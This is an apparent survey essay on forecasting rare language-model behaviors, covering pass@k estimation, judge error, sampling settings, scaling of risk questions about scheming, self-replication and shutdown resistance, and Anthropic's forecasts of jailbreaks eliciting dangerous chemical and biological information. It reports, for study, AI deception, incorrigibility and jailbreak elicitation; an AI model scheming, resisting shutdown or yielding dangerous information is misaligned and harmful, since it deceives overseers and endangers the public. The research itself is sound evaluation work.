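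One method plots log pass@k against log k for small k and extends the line. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and these errors also vary in size. Pass@k may follow a power law only at large k, or never. In tests, the extended line often exceeded 100%. The second method sorts questions into bins by their observed pass rates and fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The binning puts too much weight near zero, and the forecasts for large k were too low.

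Kazdan and colleagues also assume that the questions' pass rates follow a beta distribution, but they fit it to the raw counts of successes and attempts, so a question with no successes in 1,000 attempts is stronger evidence of difficulty than one with none in 10. They also give each new sample to the question with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. More samples from easy questions add little, since success within 1,000 attempts is practically certain whether the pass rate is 25% or 75%. By their variance formula, the questions that should get the most samples have a pass rate near 1/(2k), or 1 in 2,000 for k = 1,000 attempts.

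Kazdan and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 recorded attempts per question on coding problems, math problems and the harmful requests in AdvBench, and its forecasts came closest to the measured values. The gain from choosing questions this way was hard to isolate on the real data. On simulated data, it was largest with many easy questions and a few very hard ones. If nearly every question is hard, as will often be the case when a well-trained model faces harmful requests, the rule spreads samples almost evenly and helps little. Kazdan and colleagues also state that they can't estimate single-attempt pass rates below about 1 in 10,000, so they can't check forecasts about rarer successes. The method also assumes that each question's pass rate stays fixed, which excludes attackers who learn from failed attempts.

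Forecasts across model sizes can also use pass@k. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one law to model size and number of attempts, then used it to predict the single-attempt accuracy of larger models. The predictions were generally more accurate than those from a fit to single-attempt accuracy alone, but less accurate than those from their own method, which shows small models part of a worked solution so that they score above zero.

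### When success means harm

Automatic tests check code, and although a weak set of tests can pass a wrong program, they are far more reliable than any judge of harm. A judge that is wrong once in a thousand harmless answers would be excellent for most purposes, but it is useless for measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000. If a model has true harm rate p, and the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share e of harmless ones, then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out in equivalent terms,

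$$\text{flagged rate} = p\,s + (1-p)\,e.$$

Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer (s = 1) and wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000.

| True harm rate | Flagged answers per 100,000 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 101 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,099 | 9% |

At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about 100 of the 101 flagged answers are false alarms. If the rows represent models of increasing size, the true rate rises a hundredfold over the first three while the flagged rate rises by 10%. The measured curve is flat at the judge's error rate, then turns upward near 1 in 1,000, so a steady rise looks like a sudden jump. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, PassUntil with r = 2 would also stop too early, after about 2,000 answers instead of 200,000, almost certainly on two false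 alarms.

Hu and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. They counted an Emoji Movie answer as correct if the film's title appeared anywhere in it, and some titles are common words, such as "It". Accidental matches gave large and small models similar pass rates on those titles, so they removed nine of the 50 questions. A harm rate that hardly changes with model size should likewise raise suspicion of judges' mistakes, though these are harder to remove than questions with common-word titles.

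In principle, an evaluator can subtract the judge's error rate from the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of answers labeled by people, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such error rates to correct the measured rate and give it a confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds limits on how bad the judge can plausibly be, which reduces noise when labels are scarce but introduces a small bias. These methods are not enough for the example, where the true rate is 0.00001 and the judge's error rate is 0.001. The evaluator would have to know the error rate to within about 0.00001, which would take around 10 million labeled harmless answers and still leave an uncertainty as large as the true rate.

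A second judge is more practical, because it only has to read the flagged answers. If it also wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, independently of the first judge, the 100 false alarms per 100,000 answers fall to 0.1, and about nine in ten confirmed flags are real. But the judges' mistakes probably won't be independent. If one judge wrongly flags an answer, perhaps because it sounds dangerous but contains nothing usable, another judge is likely to flag it too. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 50 false alarms remain for each real case. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that several kinds of bias easily sway even strong models used as judges, and two judges with the same bias will tend to make the same mistakes.

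A second judge can't recover harmful answers that the first judge missed, and it will miss some that the first judge caught. If two judges each independently catch 80% of harmful answers, both will catch 64%. That is tolerable if the share is the same at every model size, but a judge may well overlook a small model's clumsy instructions and catch a large model's fluent ones, which would make the curve too steep. People could read all the flagged answers in the example, about 100 per real case, but at a true rate of 1 in 10 million they would have to read about 10,000 per real case.

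### Temperature and sampling cutoffs

Lowering the temperature reduces rare answers by a larger factor than common ones, so it changes the slope of a scaling curve as well as its height. Suppose the first token decides between refusing and complying, and the probability of complying rises from 0.1% in a small model to 1% in a larger one. At a temperature of 0.7, these probabilities become 0.005% and 0.14%, which is a 27-fold rise instead of a tenfold one.

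Cutoffs are worse, because they can set a probability to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. Both discard the other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities. In the earlier example with four possible next words, a top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities add up to 0.92, so "that" never appears. If any token of a harmful answer falls outside the cutoff, sampling can never produce that answer.

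A cutoff can also create a jump in the measured rate. With a top-p threshold of 0.95, a model that assigns 96% probability to a refusing first token and 4% to a complying one will always refuse. A slightly larger model that assigns them 94% and 6% will comply 6% of the time. The measured rate rises from zero to 6%, although the underlying probability rose only by half.

Developers' recommended settings are therefore a poor basis for comparing rare behaviors. Van Adrichem and colleagues list settings that range from a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20 for Qwen3 to a temperature of 1.0 with top-k at 64 for Gemma-3. Even within Qwen2.5, the two smallest models have a stronger repetition penalty than the larger ones. An evaluator who wants a scaling curve should use the same settings for every model size and turn off the cutoffs. The rate that users would see under the deployed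 settings must be measured separately.

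## Risk questions answered by 255 pretrained models

Resampling takes many attempts and a reliable judge because a model can write anything. When a question has two fixed answers, such as whether the model would object to being shut down, the evaluator can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a single pass, without a judge. Even the smallest model gives a score above zero, so the evaluator can always fit a curve across model sizes.

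In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a large collection of such questions, written by language models, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. The collection covers 154 narrow behaviors, with labels such as "no shut down" and "desire for wide usage", and each question has an answer that matches the behavior. Perez and colleagues studied how the answers changed with scale in closed models, and Held and colleagues later did the same with 255 base models that anyone can download.

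### Small models on three kinds of text

The 255 models comprise 85 trained on each of three text collections: CommonPile (public-domain and openly licensed material), DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages), and Nemotron-CC (web pages mixed with synthetic rephrasings). Training budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). A fixed budget allows a larger model trained on less text or a smaller one trained on more, so the researchers tried several combinations at each budget. They based the scaling curves on the best, so each curve has far fewer than 85 points.

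These are small models. Their training budgets correspond to roughly 90 million to 900 million parameters, under the usual approximations of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The score for a behavior is the average probability of the answer that matches it. Single behaviors give noisy curves, so Held and colleagues averaged the scores within five clusters. Their list assigns only 28 of the 154 behaviors to a cluster. The self-improvement cluster has six behaviors, including wanting more training compute. Influence has eight, including wanting a large following, and self-replication has three, including wanting to build other AIs with the same goals. Scheming has six, including being okay with deceiving users to help them. Incorrigibility (resisting correction or shutdown) has five.

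### The relative scaling law

Held and colleagues designed their method to compare how fast two scores improve. They assume that error E falls as a power of training compute F, and then take the ratio of the error on a treatment, the set of questions under study, to the error on a baseline set:

$$E(F) = \alpha F^{-\beta}, \qquad G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{baseline}} - \beta_{\text{treatment}}.$$

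The constant γ sets the initial gap, and the exponent Δβ determines how the gap changes. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 10^Δβ. The ratio falls if Δβ is negative, because the treatment improves faster than the baseline, and rises if Δβ is positive, because the treatment improves more slowly. Held and colleagues interpret the exponent only if its sign is significant at p < 0.05 in a bootstrap test, which refits the law to resampled data.

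For example, on the exam set MMLU, the loss of models trained on Nemotron-CC fell from 2.45 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.56 at 10^20 on science and math questions, and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. From these endpoints, β is about 0.098 for science and math and 0.146 for the humanities, so Δβ is about −0.048, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of humanities loss to science and math loss by 0.89. The humanities loss starts 29% above the science and math baseline and ends 3% above it.

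Held and colleagues describe this as convergence, but taken literally, their formula implies that the humanities loss would fall below the baseline before compute grows another tenfold, and the gap would then widen in the other direction. They treat their laws as empirical diagnostics rather than fundamental laws, which seems right, because an exponent can summarize a trend well over two orders of magnitude and still predict the next order of magnitude poorly.

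### Which risks rose with compute

Answers in the self-improvement, influence and self-replication clusters became more probable as compute grew, while the probability of answers in the scheming and incorrigibility clusters stayed flat or fell. The slopes below are in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. For the three rising clusters, Held and colleagues give only the direction in the text, not the slopes.

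| Cluster | CommonPile | DCLM Baseline | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | rising | rising | rising |
| Influence | rising | rising | rising |
| Self-replication | rising | rising | rising |
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Incorrigibility | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

The steepest slope, −0.39, amounts to a drop of less than 0.8 percentage points over the hundredfold range of compute. If the smallest models gave the incorrigible answer a probability of 50%, the largest would give it about 49.2%. The slopes also depend on the training text. The incorrigibility slope is about ten times steeper for models trained on the two web-based collections than for those trained on CommonPile, and the rising clusters also rose much faster on web text. A forecast for a larger model would therefore have to specify its training text.

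For the relative comparison, Held and colleagues used self-improvement as the baseline. Influence and self-replication stayed near it on all three collections, while scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to it. The relative result is more consistent than the absolute one, but a relative decline can be mistaken for an absolute one. On CommonPile, scheming declined relative to the baseline only because the self-improvement score rose. The scheming score itself didn't fall, so a developer worried about scheming needs to know the absolute slope.

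Held and colleagues interpret the split as one between risks tied to competence, which grow with scale, and adversarial risks, which pretraining alone doesn't seem to produce. Their clusters don't match this division exactly. Wanting to acquire power counts as influence, but wanting to do so discreetly counts as scheming. Wanting to become more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators counts as self-improvement, although it sounds at least as adversarial as some of the incorrigibility items.

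Another possible explanation is that larger models simply imitate human writing more accurately. People often write approvingly about becoming more capable or popular, but seldom about deceiving those they work for. If the slopes of individual behaviors showed the item about defying one's creators falling while the rest of its cluster rose, tone or social acceptability would be a better explanation than competence.

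### Letters, words or both

How much a score changes with scale depends partly on the answer format. Held and colleagues compared three formats on four-option MMLU questions. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator scores only "A", "B", "C" or "D". In the continuation format, the prompt leaves the options out and the evaluator scores the text of each one, such as "Nitrogen". In the combined format, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator scores the letter and text together, as in "A. Nitrogen". R² is the share of the variation in loss that scale accounts for.

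| Format | R² | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Continuation | 0.68 | 57.7% |
| Letter and text | 0.61 | 81.3% |

Answer letters give the best accuracy, but the loss on them tracks model size poorly. To do well, a model has to connect an option's content to an arbitrary label, which small models often can't do even if they know something about the subject. Continuations reflect that partial knowledge, but accuracy is much lower. The combined format is nearly as accurate as letters and keeps most of the predictability of continuations.

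Some of that predictability may have little to do with knowledge. Since the prompt contains the full option, the log-probability of the text after "A" mostly measures how well the model copies. If the model copies all four options equally well, copying doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it still affects the loss on the right answer. The loss can then improve smoothly because larger models copy better. The BIG-Bench results of Wei and colleagues have the same problem, since the log-probabilities of right and wrong options rose together.

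Like the letter format, the risk questions have very short answers, each a single word. "Yes" and "no" have meanings that "A" and "B" lack, so they may be easier for a small model, but the MMLU comparison doesn't show how much signal they provide.

### When synonyms compete for probability

Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" avoids a problem that affects continuations. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", and the wrong ones include "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for the rarer phrase "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can score higher and the model gets the question wrong.

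Their remedy divides each option's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt that leaves out the question. A rare phrase is then scored by how much more likely the question makes it. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The corrected score is no longer the probability that the model gives an answer.

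*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives a way to check whether synonyms could have changed a result. The unassigned probability is 1 minus the total probability of the listed options. If it is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, reassigning it to account for synonyms cannot change which option is most probable. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, the unassigned probability is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so "Whirlpool bath" would stay ahead even if "Puddle" received all of the unassigned probability.

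Listing the options in the prompt greatly increased the total probability that models put on them. For models trained to follow instructions, the list and two worked examples ruled out any effect of synonyms on at least 95% of questions. But two of the base models, OPT 30B and a GPT-3 model called curie, became substantially less accurate when the prompt listed the options, even though they put more probability on them. Getting a model to answer in the required form therefore doesn't guarantee that it answers well, which matters here because the risk study uses base models.

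The same check works for risk questions. If a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and "no" 0.15, the remaining 0.65 is on other continuations, perhaps "Absolutely" or another question. That remainder is far larger than the 0.05 gap between "yes" and "no", so the evaluator can't tell which answer the model favors.

Evaluators often account for the unassigned probability by normalizing, which means dividing each option's probability by the total for all the offered options. In this example, "yes" becomes 57% and "no" 43%. Normalizing can also change the trend across model sizes. Suppose a small model gives each answer 0.10 and a larger one gives each 0.30 because it has learned the expected answer format. The raw probability of the risky answer triples, while the normalized probability stays at 50%. Held and colleagues define their score as the average probability of the risk-aligned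 answer, which doesn't specify whether they normalized. However, learning the format should raise scores in all five clusters, so it can't by itself explain why two of them didn't rise.

A drift toward "yes" in larger models could separate the clusters. If "yes" is the risky answer to 70% of a cluster's questions, and a larger model is one percentage point more likely to answer "yes" to each question, the cluster's normalized score rises by 0.4 points, as much as the steepest slope in the risk results. The effect cancels out only if "yes" and "no" are each the risky answer to half the questions.

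### From log-probability to accuracy

Normalizing can weaken the relationship between a question's score and training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed each question's score through every step from log-probability to accuracy. For five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score at each step tracked training compute across the models in a family.

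The evaluator first converts the log-probability of the right option into a probability. This preserves the order of the models, so their rank correlation with compute doesn't change. The evaluator then normalizes over the options, which weakens the correlation sharply. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 before normalizing and about 40% after it. Converting the normalized probabilities to all-or-nothing accuracy weakens the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did little further damage, but it couldn't restore the correlation lost in normalizing.

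Normalizing does so much damage because it brings in the wrong options. The following three hypothetical models answer one question with four options.

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Log-probability of right option | Normalized share | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −3.9 | 40% | yes |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | −2.3 | 33% | no |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.9 | 67% | yes |

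The log-probability rises steadily, but the share dips and recovers, and the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, right and wrong options generally gained probability together as compute grew, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is nearly as probable as the right one.

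Risk questions with two answers should be easier to forecast than MMLU in two respects, since they have only one competing answer and an average probability avoids the final all-or-nothing step. For an MMLU question about nitrogen, however, the training text contains more true statements than false ones, so a model that predicts the text better should usually become more confident in the right answer. Nothing similar determines whether such a model becomes more or less likely to answer yes to "Would you object to being shut down?", because one collection of training text might contain more science fiction and another more technical writing.

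### Forecasting in two stages

If accuracy is hard to predict from compute but log-probability is easier to predict, a forecaster can predict accuracy in two stages. The first stage fits the loss on the right answers (their negative log-probability) as a function of compute. The second fits accuracy as a function of that loss, usually with an S-shaped curve. To forecast a large model's accuracy, the forecaster extends the first curve to that model's compute, then uses the second curve to convert the predicted loss into accuracy.

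Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of this kind for ARC Challenge. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the performance of the 405-billion-parameter model. The small models alone weren't enough to fit the second stage, so Meta added its older and larger Llama 2 models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a smaller test, which fits separate curves for 17 tasks and combines them. For a model left out of every fit, the predicted average score was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865.

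Held and colleagues used the same procedure on MMLU. They fitted the first stage, from compute to loss, to their small models, and the second, from loss to accuracy, to those models plus an 8-billion-parameter model of their own. They then tested the second stage on three families of open models they had kept out of the fit, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that loss predicted accuracy reliably across them. An appendix extends the two stages to other benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag. They never fitted a second stage for the risk questions, so for scheming they link compute only to the probability of a word, not to the answers models give.

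Researchers still disagree about how reliable the procedure is, even for ordinary benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted task performance to pretraining loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, reversed direction, jumped, or followed no clear trend.

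Lourie and colleagues also found that conclusions could depend on the text used to compute the loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to perform better at the same loss than models trained on another. The order reversed when the loss was computed on program code instead of web text. Results on the same benchmark could also differ between studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which used a different number of answer options.

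This is a strong reason not to assume that a trend exists before checking, but it is weaker evidence against Held and colleagues' MMLU result. Most of the failures that Lourie and colleagues counted involve loss on general text, while Held and colleagues used loss on the answers themselves, in a format they chose because it gave smooth curves. Lourie and colleagues also count a sudden rise as a failure, although an S-shaped second stage could fit one. They acknowledge that their data come from only two projects and that better methods might remove some of the difficulties.

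They argue that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one of the two studies because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was visible in the other study, which covered a wider range. A scheming score that stays flat between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP could be flat for the same reason.

Other results show that the more accurate method depends on the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates the accuracy of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to a point in its training with about 18 times the compute. On ARC Challenge, an exponential curve based on loss was off by 13 percentage points, while a curve based on other features of the model's predictions was off by 2. On the easier version of the same exam, the loss curve was nearly perfect and the other curve was off by 5 points. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy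 directly to compute, which worked well on ordinary benchmarks. They found that two-stage fits extrapolated less accurately on their data because the errors of the stages compound.

A forecaster also needs models that do well enough to show where the second curve rises. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that an earlier forecast for Delphi, a series of models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP, had to take its second stage from other developers' models because every model in the series scored at chance. This works when the same relation holds across model families, but it may not hold when models are close in ability. In another experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank seven weak models by the log-probability of worked solutions. Agreement with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.33 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on Humanity's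 Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The test was severe because the true differences were under two percentage points, but the changes in the risk scores are even smaller.

### From a stated answer to an action

A second stage for risk would need a measured behavior instead of accuracy. For incorrigibility, evaluators could give a range of models both the yes-or-no questions and tasks in which a model can interfere with its own shutdown, then check whether models with higher scores on the questions interfere more often. The 255 models are poorly suited to this test. A base model with under a billion parameters can hardly carry out a multi-step task, so it would fail to resist shutdown however it answered the questions. To fit a curve, evaluators would need larger models, and enough of them would have to interfere with their shutdown.

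Without that evidence, the score shows how a model completes text about an AI. A base model has no fixed character, and if the same question followed a paragraph from a thriller about a rogue computer, the probability of "yes" might change by far more than 0.39 points. Agreeing with a statement about deception also takes much less ability than deceiving someone. Scheming requires a model to track a goal and what its overseers know over many steps, and a small model's answer to one question is weak evidence about whether it can do that.

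Current models use far more training compute than these runs. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 100,000 times the compute of the largest run. If we extended the steepest slope that far, the incorrigibility score would fall by only another two percentage points. This extrapolation is not a reliable forecast, because a small error in the slope or a bend in the curve would change the score by more than that. Run-to-run variation alone may cause an error that large. When van Adrichem and colleagues forecast math scores from one training run per budget instead of averaging several, their mean error rose from 3.3 percentage points to 10.2.

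Post-training is likely to change the answers more than scale does, since developers train assistants on how to talk about themselves. Held and colleagues leave the effect of post-training to future work. Post-training also makes the questions harder to interpret, especially those about scheming. An assistant trained to sound harmless will assign a low probability to "yes" when asked if it would deceive its users, even if it would. The score on that question could therefore fall while the risk rises.

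## Anthropic's forecasts of rare harmful answers

An average over many prompts can stay low even if a few of them are quite likely to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, study those few in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use measurements on only 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the worst of, say, 100,000 user prompts will be. They extrapolate to heavier use of the same model, not to larger models.

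Anthropic's method gives each query a continuous measure of risk, either its elicitation probability or a proxy for it. This is the useful part of the method for comparing model sizes, since evaluators could track the measure from one model to the next.

### Three proxies for harmful help

Jones and colleagues tested requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they chose a one-sentence answer containing dangerous information and picked a keyword from it, such as the name of a necessary ingredient. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries per substance, each meant to draw out the answer without hinting at it. The researchers discarded queries that contained the keyword, because a real attacker wouldn't know it yet.

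Ideally, Anthropic's researchers would have measured the probability of any useful answer, summed over every text a judge would count as useful. They used three proxies instead. One, the probability of a fixed sentence, takes a single forward pass per query with teacher forcing, but it excludes every other wording, even the same facts in a different order.

The probability of the keyword, given the query and the preceding part of the sentence, takes as little compute to calculate as the probability of the full sentence and is usually much higher. It applies to an attacker who can write the opening of the model's answer, so it leaves out the step at which a model would normally refuse. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the opening, then a 60% chance of producing the keyword and a 50% chance of finishing the sentence as written. The full sentence has a probability of 3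 in a million, while the keyword has a probability of 60%. Further refusal training could make the opening 100 times less likely and leave the keyword at 60%. The keyword probability therefore mostly measures capability, while the sentence probability reflects both capability and propensity.

Of the three proxies, the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere is the closest to what a user would experience, since it allows any wording and lets the model refuse. It also takes by far the most computation, because drawing 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries means generating a million answers per substance, compared with 10,000 passes for either of the other proxies. The keyword search is also a crude test, since it counts refusals that name the ingredient in a warning and wrong instructions that mention it, and misses correct instructions that describe the ingredient in other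 words.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Let Q_p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. From 1,000 queries, an evaluator can estimate Q_p(100) fairly well and Q_p(1,000) roughly, but has no data on Q_p(100,000). Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it after converting each probability p into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. Any forecast of ψ therefore converts back into a valid probability.

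The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

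$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

At the score Q_ψ(n) that one query in n exceeds, S equals 1/n. Substituting this and solving for the score gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad -\log Q_p(n) = e^{-Q_\psi(n)} = C\,n^{-1/|a|},$$

where C = e^(b/a). The result has the same form as the task scaling law of Hu and colleagues, with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters.

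In the Gumbel-tail method, the evaluator ranks the scores and treats the highest of 1,000 as the 1-in-1,000 level, the second highest as the 1-in-500 level, and so on. The evaluator then fits a line through the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares and reads the forecast off the line at a larger n.

For example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third for a tenfold increase in queries. The method assumes that −log p keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase.

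| Queries | −log p | Score ψ | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the measured value at 1,000 queries were three times higher, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.061, and if it were three times lower, 0.003. Real fits use ten points instead of two, but with 1,000 queries those points only cover the range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line beyond the data by twice the range they cover.

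Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail by analogy with pretraining, where the log of the loss falls roughly in a straight line against the log of the compute. Sending more queries and keeping the worst is a kind of search, so they suggest that more queries may act like more optimization. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but whether to use it has to depend on how well it forecasts.

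### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues scored the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and much larger sets simulating deployment, then compared each forecast with the value measured on the large set. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −log p, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

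The errors below are averages measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of 10, and 1.7 is a factor of about 50.

| Quantity | Proxy | Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | fixed sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | keyword | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | fixed sentence | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

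Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries, where n ranges from 10,000 to 90,000. It is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusal training) among those queries. The forecast is Q_p(n). Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely reduced the baseline's, probably because the ten highest of 1,000 scores are further into the tail than the ten highest of 100. Jones and colleagues also report absolute errors, all below 0.02, but small absolute errors are not very informative when nearly all the probabilities are tiny.

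The paper reports that forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time in the worst-query tests, and 86% of the time when forecasting misuse from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The 86% figure is more widely quoted, and it is the only one given in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. Each substance has 100,000 queries, enough for only one split into 900 and 90,000, so 19 substances and four models would yield at most 76 such forecasts for a given proxy.

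Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.1 and 0.9. Such queries produce the behavior routinely. The researchers forecast behavior frequency only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, where m is the size of the evaluation set. To make the forecast, the evaluator uses the fitted line to find the n at which Q_p(n) equals the threshold. In the worked example, one query in about 2.6 million would exceed 0.1.

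Reading the line this way also explains why the baseline did so badly. In the example, a tenfold change in n moves the score by only 0.41, so underestimating the score by 1.2 makes the behavior look a thousand times rarer than it is. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved their error, to about 0.4, which suggests that much of the error came from random variation between evaluation sets.

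Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

A deployment can have a high chance of producing at least one harmful answer even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. A million queries with a 1 in a million chance each would produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. To forecast this chance, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries, drawing ordinary queries from the evaluation data and the rarest ones from the fitted line. They counted only one fixed sentence as harmful, so the true chance of getting dangerous information in some wording would be higher.

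The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this overestimation to the ranking step. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but on average (in logarithms) it is closer to a 1-in-1,800 event. The tenth highest is much closer to its assumed frequency. The top scores are therefore too high for the ranks they receive, which makes the forecast rise too fast. Other ways of assigning ranks remove this bias. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the paper notes that it isn't a dependable safety margin because its size varies with the shape of the tail.

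### Sampling the answers instead

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to check that the results didn't depend on fixed sentences. They used 10,000 queries per substance, usually sampled 100 answers to each query, and counted the answers that contained the keyword. They excluded any substance for which a query in a preliminary set of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

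Sampling brings back the problem of zeros, because a query with no hits in 100 answers has an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. Such a query can't be one of the ten points on the line, so when fewer than ten queries for a substance had any hits, the researchers drew 500 answers per query. They couldn't use the log-normal baseline because it needs a score for every query.

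Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17 when they used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to predict the risk across 1,000 to 10,000 deployment queries. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation gave an error of 0.47. The paper's main text gives the forecasts' absolute error as 0.172, but its appendix gives 0.12. When no evaluation query reached a risk of 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 three times out of four. That figure reflects misses but not false alarms.

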